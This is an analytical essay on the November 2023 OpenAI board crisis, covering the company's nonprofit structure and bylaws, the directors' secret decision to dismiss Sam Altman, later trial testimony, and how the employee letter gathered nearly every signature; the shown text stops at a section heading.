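# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as evidence on staff loyalty and formal oversight

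## OpenAI's board, its legal powers and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence developer in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit board still controlled it in November 2023, although it had taken billions of dollars from investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

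The explanation for how this could happen starts with the board's legal powers and the fact that nobody had authority over it, which is unusual for a company of that size.

### A company under a charity

The parent organisation was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founding papers are public because charities must register with California's attorney general. Under the certificate of incorporation attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the corporation has no stock, its property is irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes, and none of its net income may go to any director, officer or private person.

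A charity cannot sell shares in itself, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a new kind of for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond it. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds.

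By 2023 the chain had more links. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* lays them out. The nonprofit owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, a company whose job was to govern the for-profit side. A separate holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and most investors, and it owned the larger part of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. Orders, in other words, came down through OpenAI GP LLC, while profits would go up to the holding company and to Microsoft. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025 with a public benefit corporation under a renamed nonprofit, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.)

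Microsoft, venture capital firms and employees all had a financial stake in OpenAI. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a National Public Radio report carried by WMOT. Employees held claims on future profits that worked much like shares in a start-up. The outside directors held no equity, and Altman held none directly. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, quote OpenAI's own description of his only interest, which was indirect, through a small investment that a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator made before he worked at OpenAI full time.

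None of these stakes carried a vote on who ran OpenAI. In an ordinary start-up, as Fan and Nguyen explain, venture investors take board seats along with their shares, and the board answers to the stockholders, so whoever holds most of the voting stock can ultimately replace the chief executive. OpenAI's investors and employees instead joined in 2019 as limited partners, with a claim on profits but no part in management. According to OpenAI's announcement, they signed agreements that the nonprofit kept control and that the company's obligation to its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Microsoft had no vote either. Confino (2023) reported on 20 November 2023, in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors had not needed the consent of even their largest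 backer.

The directors owed their legal duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its website named humanity, not the investors, as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would no longer apply. A director could therefore vote for something that cost the investors a great deal of money without breaching their duty for that reason alone, whereas an ordinary company director who knowingly did so would find it much harder to justify.

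### What the bylaws allowed

A nonprofit corporation can have members, who elect and remove the directors much as shareholders do in other companies. Under the bylaws in the same OpenAI filing, which took effect in January 2016, the directors were themselves the members. The certificate of incorporation, a month older, provided for no members at all, but under either document nobody outside the board had a vote. Only the directors could elect or remove a director or change the bylaws. No investor, employee or founder outside the board could remove a director without a court order.

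Acting as members, the directors could remove a fellow director with or without cause. They could do this by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, if the signers had as many votes as removal would have required at a meeting with everyone present, which meant four signatures on a board of six.

Only the directors acting as a board could dismiss the chief executive, and the rules for this were stricter than those for removing a director. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a written decision without a meeting required every director's consent. If the provisions are read together, however, four of the six directors could still act quickly. They could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent. The remaining four would then be the whole board and could remove Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Altman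 and Brockman would have had no warning of either step.

It is unclear how much of the 2016 text still applied in 2023. It allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the directors had probably amended at least that clause. However, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk in 2026, concluded that until October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive.

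A majority of OpenAI's board was easier to assemble in November 2023 than in January, because it took four votes instead of five. The board started the year with nine members, and three left before the autumn and were not replaced. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor with stakes in other AI companies, left in March to avoid conflicts of interest. Shivon Zilis, another venture capitalist, resigned the same month. The third was Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

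Six directors remained. Altman, Brockman (company president and board chairman) and Sutskever (chief scientist) were OpenAI executives. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

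The board had six members, so a majority required four votes. The three independent directors needed one of the executives to join them, and Sutskever did. On a board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

### From the dismissal to the agreement

Fan and Nguyen reconstruct the sequence largely from press reports and public posts, and later testimony fills in some of it.

- Friday 17 November, around noon Pacific time: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, having voted to dismiss Altman, told him on a video call. Altman testified in 2026 that he warned them against announcing it in a blog post and that they replied it was too late to stop, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial for *The Verge*.
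- Friday, shortly afterwards: In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and took the chairmanship from Brockman while keeping him as an employee.
- Friday, later in the day: Brockman resigned from the company. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned as well.
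- Saturday 18 November: Unnamed sources told reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as mediator. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Murati went back to her old post.
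- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.
- Monday, the same day: OpenAI employees addressed the staff letter to the board, saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it.
- Tuesday 21 November, late in the evening: OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new initial board of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman resumed their jobs the next day, neither of them with a seat on the board.

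### Authority on paper and in practice

The directors had the legal power to make their decision, but it lasted less than a week. Four terms help to describe what went wrong. A principal is a person or body that others are supposed to act for, and that may direct or dismiss them. Formal authority is the legal right to decide. Effective control, which economists call real authority, is the ability to get a decision carried out, with or without the legal right to make it. Nominal oversight is formal authority over an organisation without effective control of it.

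At OpenAI the principal was the nonprofit board. Humanity may have been the beneficiary, but it had no way to control the company. The board had formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and Altman had publicly presented this as a safeguard. In a June 2023 interview, he said that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. It was still unknown whether employees would keep working for OpenAI, and investors keep funding it, if the board fired him.

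On 20 November, before the negotiations ended, Mathews (2023) argued in *Fortune* that OpenAI's structure would be proven a failure if the directors asked Altman to return and then resigned. Mathews argued that this outcome would show that OpenAI could not take billions from a large technology company and stay free of that company's control.

Altman's return leaves open whether the board ever had effective control. The board may never have had it, in which case any attempt to remove a popular chief executive would have ended in much the same way. It may also have had effective control on the Friday morning and lost it over the weekend, through bad timing or its own handling of the dismissal. The difference matters to anyone designing a board to oversee an AI developer, because better preparation would help a board that starts with control but do little for one that never had it. It is also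 not obvious that Microsoft's money was the main reason Altman returned. The employees could make a threat of their own, and their support made Microsoft's threat stronger.

The first question is what took effective control away from this board, or kept it from ever having any. That needs to be settled before asking how much a single case can show about whether an AI developer's formal overseers can discipline its leaders when staff and investors side with those leaders.

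### Who the witnesses are

The Associated Press report from the morning after the dismissal (O'Brien, 2023) opened with the board's own statement, but for what happened inside the negotiations, reporters relied heavily on employees, investors and others close to one side or the other, most of whom spoke anonymously. Their accounts were fresh, but they gave them while the talks were still going on, when a well-placed leak could change the outcome. For example, an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* reported that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an ally of Altman, had sent a journalist negative information about the board.

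That investigation and later books by journalists go deeper than the daily reporting could. *The New Yorker* described a file of about 70 pages, containing internal messages and documents, that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board. These records do not depend on anyone's memory, though the compilers selected them to make a case. Much of the rest of the narrative relies on interviews, often with unnamed people, and participants dispute parts of it. Altman, for example, told the magazine he did not remember a remark it attributed to him.

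Almost all the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about a different dispute. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and launched a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) listed what was left of the original 26 claims. Four against OpenAI and its executives were still going to trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. None of them required deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

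The dismissal came into the case because it bore on Altman's honesty. Musk's lawyers devoted significant time to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and their first question to Altman on cross-examination was whether he was completely trustworthy. He said he believed so. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) summarises what the jurors heard about 2023. Toner, on video, and McCauley spoke about the decision. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board sharply criticising Altman, and explained why he later signed the staff letter. The exhibits included text messages from the crisis. In one exchange Altman, then out of office, asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she answered that they were very bad.

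Witnesses under oath, unlike anonymous sources, risk prosecution if they lie, and lawyers for the other side can question them. This applies to both trial testimony and depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial, parts of which became public from 2025 onwards. But the witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and nearly all of them had been involved in the dispute. Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted the court to remove him from his post. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats when Altman came back. Sutskever had switched sides within four days. Much of the testimony came from questioning by lawyers for Musk, who owned a rival company. The text messages are a better guide to what people believed at the time because their senders were not writing for a jury, although lawyers chose which messages the jury would see.

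Legal pleadings deserve less weight than any of this evidence. Musk alleged in his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, that Microsoft and Altman forced a majority of the board to resign and installed "compliant allies" whom Altman had handpicked. Musk is an interested party, and his account fits poorly with the fact that D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. OpenAI's filings are also advocacy, reliable on which claims were before the court but much less so on anyone's motives.

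The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as WMOT reported, and one of Musk's lawyers immediately said they would appeal. Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors had ruled only on the three-year time limit. They made no finding on whether Altman had misled the board in 2023 or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

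## How the directors decided to dismiss Altman and what they did not prepare

Sutskever considered removing Altman for at least a year before voting to do so. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that "planning" was the wrong word because removal did not look feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd in 2023 created that majority. His trial testimony in May 2026 suggests that he was more active than this. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board and discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

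Sutskever could do nothing without the three independent directors. By his own account, he had seldom dealt with two of them, Toner and McCauley, in 2023 before he spoke to Toner about Altman's management. Toner testified that this conversation was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. The talks grew to include all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

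### The memo and the signatures

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He had already made these accusations to the three directors in conversation, and the memo was meant to support them. He testified that he thought Altman should be dismissed. He also wrote the directors a similar memo criticising Brockman.

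Most of the screenshots, and possibly all, came from Murati, as did much of the story around them. One section concerns a lie that Altman allegedly told her, and another concerns "subtle retaliation" after she gave him feedback. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished document, though he had no definite memory of doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. In effect, the directors received Murati's experience of working for Altman, selected and arranged by Sutskever, with some of his own added.

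Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, and he used a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. When asked why he had not given it to Altman, he said that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman the next day. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, signing a document meant they did not have to give him notice of a meeting.

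### What the directors held against Altman

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Among themselves, the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which covered Altman's honesty with them and his resistance to their oversight. Field reports that Toner also cited manipulation of the board's processes and problems with Altman's management.

The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner told the jury that the board learned of it from social media and that she was used to not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had said the same in an interview two years earlier (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Zilis, who was a director at the time, supported this account, testifying that the board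 "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point despite having little else in common.

Altman has answered that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and did not foresee what would follow. That is true, and it makes it easier to understand why he did not tell the board, but it is less convincing as a defence of how he treated them. Three of the directors in 2022 were executives who would have known about the launch anyway, so the ones left to find out from Twitter were the outside directors, whose job was to supervise the executives.

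A second complaint was about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Altman owned the fund, and Field lists his stake among the matters on which he allegedly misled the directors or left something out. This mattered because the directors relied on him having no financial interests that might conflict with the nonprofit's. When the ownership became public, OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it and that the arrangement was temporary. That explanation addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not why he had not told the directors about his ownership.

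The complaint about safety reviews has the most direct evidence. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board, separate from the board of directors, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati had gone to Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the review.

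In response, Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, asked Sutskever whether he knew if the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, and whether Altman had been for or against it. He did not know the answer to either question. This helps Altman against a charge that he released an unreviewed model, but does little to rebut the memo's accusation that he misquoted the company's lawyer to its chief technology officer. The review was also not particularly strict. According to Lopatto, Toner described the body's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

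There was also a quarrel over Toner, who published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, talked with Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, argued in *OpenAI #12* that Altman tried to force Toner out by misreporting to one director what another had said about her, and that this alone justified dismissing him. If this happened as he describes, it is the most serious item on the list, because Altman would have lied to the directors about one another. But Toner, one of the four people who voted Altman out, knew, or could guess, that he wanted her gone, so the dismissal was bound to look like retaliation if the dispute became public.

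Altman's general answer under oath was that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

### How much of it they had checked

Eddy questioned Sutskever at length about where his information came from. He had written in the memo that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. That came from Murati too, and he did not ask Brockman about it. He did not speak to Kwon about the safety review either. He said of asking Brockman that "it didn't occur to me", and that he fully believed what Murati was telling him.

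Sutskever had named people in the memo who could have confirmed or corrected parts of it. He suggested that the directors talk to his colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had and never discussed it with them. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He did not approach Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. The independent directors may have made inquiries without telling him. Toner's testimony shows that they talked directly to Murati, but she was already the memo's source.

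Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He took back none of his conclusions, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that a second-hand report is a reason to investigate further.

A board does not have to prove a case against a chief executive the way a prosecutor would. If the directors could no longer rely on what Altman told them, they had reason enough to dismiss him, and they did not need Murati's word on ChatGPT or the startup fund. The thin checking hurt them afterwards, because they could publish little of what the memo had led them to believe. Without having spoken to Kwon, for example, they could not safely announce that Altman had lied about what Kwon said, because Kwon might deny it the same afternoon.

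Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had done most of the preceding year's deliberation by himself. Once he approached the independent directors, they had to decide on and sign the dismissal without Altman noticing, and every extra week would have given Altman another chance to find out.

I would trust Sutskever's admissions about the memo more than his verdict on his fellow directors, mainly because the admissions embarrass him. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put the value of his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and he guessed in the deposition that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. Both would give him a motive to find fault with the old board, and he made his remarks about haste and inexperience to OpenAI's own lawyer. But he also confirmed the harshest things he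 had written about Altman, which did not help OpenAI.

### What was missing on Friday

In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" but gave no example. By the next day, Fortune (2023) reported, a leading theory was that the dismissal arose from tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial success, and from a wider dispute between "accelerationists", who want AI built quickly, and "doomers", who fear it will end in catastrophe. The directors had not claimed this. An employee who believed the theory would see the dismissal as a judgement on the company's work and their own, although the directors meant it as a judgement on Altman's honesty.

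In a second statement on Sunday, the board stood by its decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The statement was clearer about why candour mattered, but it came two days late and still gave no example.

The directors also gave Microsoft practically no warning. They had a reason for secrecy, since Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, might have called Altman at once. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and the board had not prepared an explanation of why the partnership was safe under a new chief executive. Calling Nadella on Friday morning, after all four directors had signed, would have risked only a few hours of lobbying. Because they did not, Nadella had to judge the dismissal without the directors' reasons, while Altman was available to talk to him.

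The directors had almost no plan for dealing with the staff, probably because none of them thought they would need one. When asked whether he had expected the employees to cheer, Sutskever said no, but he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He was the only one of the four who signed who worked at OpenAI. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at the offices about as often as there were board meetings. If the independent directors relied on anyone to predict how the staff would react, it would have been Sutskever, and he misjudged the reaction of nearly all of them.

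According to Brockman's post on X that evening, Murati found out about the firing on Thursday night, and the rest of the management team only after the call with Altman. Except for Murati, the managers who would have to face several hundred employees that afternoon therefore knew little more than the employees did, and a great deal depended on what she would say.

### Murati as source and successor

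Murati had long-standing complaints about Altman and had already raised them with him. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field quotes, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was generating chaos, and that Altman undermined the company's leadership when he raised concerns about her work with others first. She proposed that he come to her directly. In her deposition she stood by the criticisms, called them "completely management related", and testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

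Murati's part in the dismissal was long disputed. Fortune (2024) recalled a *New York Times* report that she had complained to the board about Altman beforehand, which she denied. The 2026 testimony makes her role hard to minimise. Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and that Murati's conversations with the directors were "a significant factor" in the decision.

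Yet Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Somebody can document a boss's faults at length, hand over the screenshots and still want the boss to change rather than leave, and the 2022 document reads like an attempt to make the relationship work. Sutskever's evidence that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman for a long time is harder to reconcile with her testimony, though he may have mistaken her venting for agreement. Either way, the directors seem to have inferred too readily from her criticism of Altman that she would defend his dismissal.

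Toner testified that Murati was then "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring about the dismissal. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, without realising that "she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that legitimising it was partly up to her.

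That is probably a fair description of Murati's influence. The staff knew her, she ran much of the company's daily work, and a statement from her that she had seen the problems herself would have carried more weight than anything the directors could write. But it conveniently shifts responsibility from the directors to her. Murati wanted the board to justify the decision before she publicly supported it, but the board needed her support to make the justification believable. The directors should have resolved this before the vote by asking her whether she would take the job and what she would tell the staff. They appointed her to lead the company through the dismissal without securing her agreement to defend it.

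Murati said she was trying to prevent a collapse. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that the company would probably have broken up if she had not moved quickly, and that at each point she knew she had to provide continuity. The remarks appear in a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

Murati's text messages from the time support some of this. When the board issued its Sunday statement, she told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it, as Field reads the message. In the early hours of Monday, with Shear about to replace her, she wrote to Altman that she was hoping Nadella could "help undo this". By then she had been working to reverse the decision for at least part of the weekend. The messages do not show whether she had waited on Friday to see which side would win, as Toner believes.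 Toner had lost her seat partly because of what Murati did, and Murati had to explain why she had helped both sides.

### Whether the secrecy was necessary

Sutskever had good reason to fear, before the vote, that Altman would make the discussions disappear. Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors to stop the dismissal, and Sutskever was the obvious candidate, as his later change of side showed. The majority might well have broken up during a week of open argument.

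Because they kept the plan secret, the directors could not test their case or find allies for it. Each interview with an executive such as Kwon or McGrew would have let another person into the secret. Sutskever did not give this as his reason for skipping the interviews, but the directors would have met the problem as soon as they tried. An outside lawyer could have questioned a handful of executives as part of a broader inquiry, such as a review of how the company reported to its board. This would also have been risky, but less so than announcing a dismissal on evidence that came largely from one colleague.

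Once the four had signed on Thursday, secrecy mattered much less, because Altman could stop the decision only by persuading one of them to reverse it. The directors had that night and the next morning to write down two or three concrete examples, agree with Murati on what she would say and decide who would call Microsoft. By Friday afternoon the vote was no longer secret, yet they continued to say almost nothing for the rest of the weekend. Until Thursday they had faced a real dilemma between secrecy and support, but it does not explain why they were still saying so little on Saturday.

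Legal advice is one of two other possible reasons the directors said so little. A lawyer would normally tell directors to say as little as possible about a dismissed executive who might sue. Altman was thinking about lawsuits too, and asked Murati that weekend whether the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. It is uncertain what legal advice the directors had. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short summary of trial coverage by *The Verge*, describes the legal guidance behind the dismissal as apparently poor, but adds that the evidence left open whether the board had consulted lawyers about it at all. Legal caution also fits poorly with the statement the directors published, which had already called Altman untruthful. That public accusation exposed them to most of the legal risk of a fuller explanation but had little of its persuasive effect.

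The other reason is that the directors wanted to protect their sources. Many of the examples in the memo would have identified Murati immediately, because only she could have supplied them. That was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but not what the directors knew from their own experience, most plainly about ChatGPT. Toner could have told the staff on Friday what she told an interviewer in May 2024 without breaking anyone's confidence. thezvi also objects that protecting Murati cannot explain keeping the reasons from Murati herself. By early Monday, at least, the directors had told her. "They've walked me through all the reasons", she texted Altman, along with "why you can't be ceo".

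A fuller explanation might have kept some of the staff on the board's side. thezvi thinks the dismissal was justified and that Altman won because his opponents made mistakes, chiefly by failing to disclose what they knew in time. On this view, OpenAI could have continued under somebody else. The employees' letter offers some support for this. In it they objected to "the process" by which the board had dismissed Altman, which leaves open the possibility that they would have accepted a better one.

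The actions of the two best-informed employees count against this view, however. Murati had lived through many of the incidents in the memo, and the directors had explained the rest of their reasons to her, but she still wanted the decision reversed. Sutskever had written the memo and never withdrew what he had written about Altman, but he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. By Monday both were asking whether the company would survive, and knowing more about Altman's failings would not have settled that question.

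So the explanation had to come early to be of much use. On Friday afternoon most employees had not yet committed themselves, and a specific account of the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, backed by Murati, might have persuaded some of them to wait. It would not have persuaded everyone. Pachocki, one of the researchers who resigned that day, was a party to one of the disputes in the memo and already knew about it. But the board only needed enough people to stay for a few days that leaving would look risky, and it gave employees no reason to stay.

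## How the staff letter gathered nearly every employee's name

About two hours after Friday's announcement, OpenAI's staff met to hear why the board had dismissed their chief executive. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a particular incident had led to the decision, and Sutskever replied that he could not give details. The journalist Karen Hao describes this exchange in her book *Empire of AI*, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI executives and employees.

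Brockman resigned at about 4 p.m., according to the timeline in Creator Economy's *OpenAI*, and the three senior researchers left the same day. These resignations are the hardest of the employees' actions for Altman that weekend to dismiss as show, because Microsoft had not yet announced any jobs and there was no letter to sign. Pachocki was a party to one of the disputes in Sutskever's memo, so he was not acting only as a loyal bystander, but he did give up his job.

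Other employees showed their support in ways that took less effort. On Saturday evening Altman posted on X that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees reposted it. Scores of them posted heart emojis, according to the podcast *Artificial* (2024). These posts were public, so anyone at the company could see which colleagues had taken Altman's side. The directors had not given employees who might have sympathised with them anything to repost.

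At about 9 p.m. on Sunday, Sutskever told the staff that Altman was not coming back and that Shear would take over. Two hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. By about 2 a.m. on Monday, according to Creator Economy's timeline, hundreds of employees were posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and signing a letter to the board. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that many of the posts went up before the letter came out and that Altman answered several of them with hearts. Many employees had therefore taken a public position before they were asked to sign.

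It is less clear who drafted the letter. It includes a long complaint about how the directors had treated the "leadership team", which had worked with them "around the clock" on a settlement. Few employees could have seen those dealings, so the drafter was probably an executive or someone working closely with one.

In Hao's account, Murati signed first, although she had told the directors on Thursday evening that she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. The directors could easily have heard that as a promise to defend their decision, though it was not quite one. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and John Schulman, a co-founder, among the other senior signers.

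### What the signers committed themselves to

The employees objected mainly to how the board had acted. They wrote that the way it dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director had jeopardised their work, and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They added that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had replaced Murati within two days. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes these passages at length.

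The signers did not claim in those passages that Altman had been honest with the board, which widened the letter's appeal a good deal. An employee who adored Altman could sign it, and so could one who thought he was slippery but that the directors had bungled his firing. Murati could sign without taking back anything she had told the board about him.

Another grievance was Toner's reply to the executives at a meeting after the dismissal. They told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed this under oath and recalled her putting it even more directly, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong.

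Toner's answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose. A charity meant to make AGI benefit humanity could in principle serve that purpose by letting a dangerous company fail. But the directors had not accused OpenAI of being dangerous, and her listeners were executives who feared for the company they ran. The drafters put the remark in the letter, where every employee could read it.

The signers demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd had left the board earlier that year.

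The wording of the threat matters most for judging how firmly the signers committed themselves to leaving. They wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes a firmer sentence that came soon after: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". Together, the two sentences are ambiguous. Newspapers could fairly report that nearly the whole company was threatening to walk out, but any signer could later point to the word "may" as evidence that they had not promised to resign.

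Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to resign if the directors refused, and the signers set no date for leaving. If the directors gave in, signers would keep their jobs under the old chief executive, and if not, they could decide then, with more information, whether to leave. Signing was therefore much less risky than resigning, as Brockman and the three researchers had done on Friday.

The directors seem to have understood this. On Monday they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks, cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

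### The running totals

Press accounts of the letter give at least half a dozen different totals, mostly because reporters counted at different times on the same day. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, posted an early count of 505 out of 700 employees, or 72%. Most other reports put the headcount at about 770, which would make 505 signatures 66%. The 700 was probably a rounded or outdated headcount.

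Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, then said about 650 of 770 employees (84%) had signed, and her colleague Will Depue later put the total at 730 (95%). The Decoder reported both figures. Engadget updated its story at 11.33 a.m. Pacific time to report more than 700 signatures (at least 91%). By the end of Monday, 747 employees (97%) had signed, according to the Financial Times. Some accounts give 745, which also rounds to 97%.

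Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gives a count of "at least 725" on Tuesday. This is lower than the figure from an earlier date, but the two are consistent because 725 is a minimum. The final figure came from unnamed people close to the matter, and the headcount was approximate, so the true share could be about a percentage point above or below 97%.

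The speed of signing is more informative than the exact percentage of staff who signed. If employees started signing at around 2 a.m., more than 700 of them had signed within nine and a half hours, during much of which people in San Francisco would normally be asleep. In Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman says that so many people signed that Google Docs temporarily crashed. Most employees probably first saw the letter when it already had a great many names on it, including their bosses'.

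### How a few signatures can bring in everyone else

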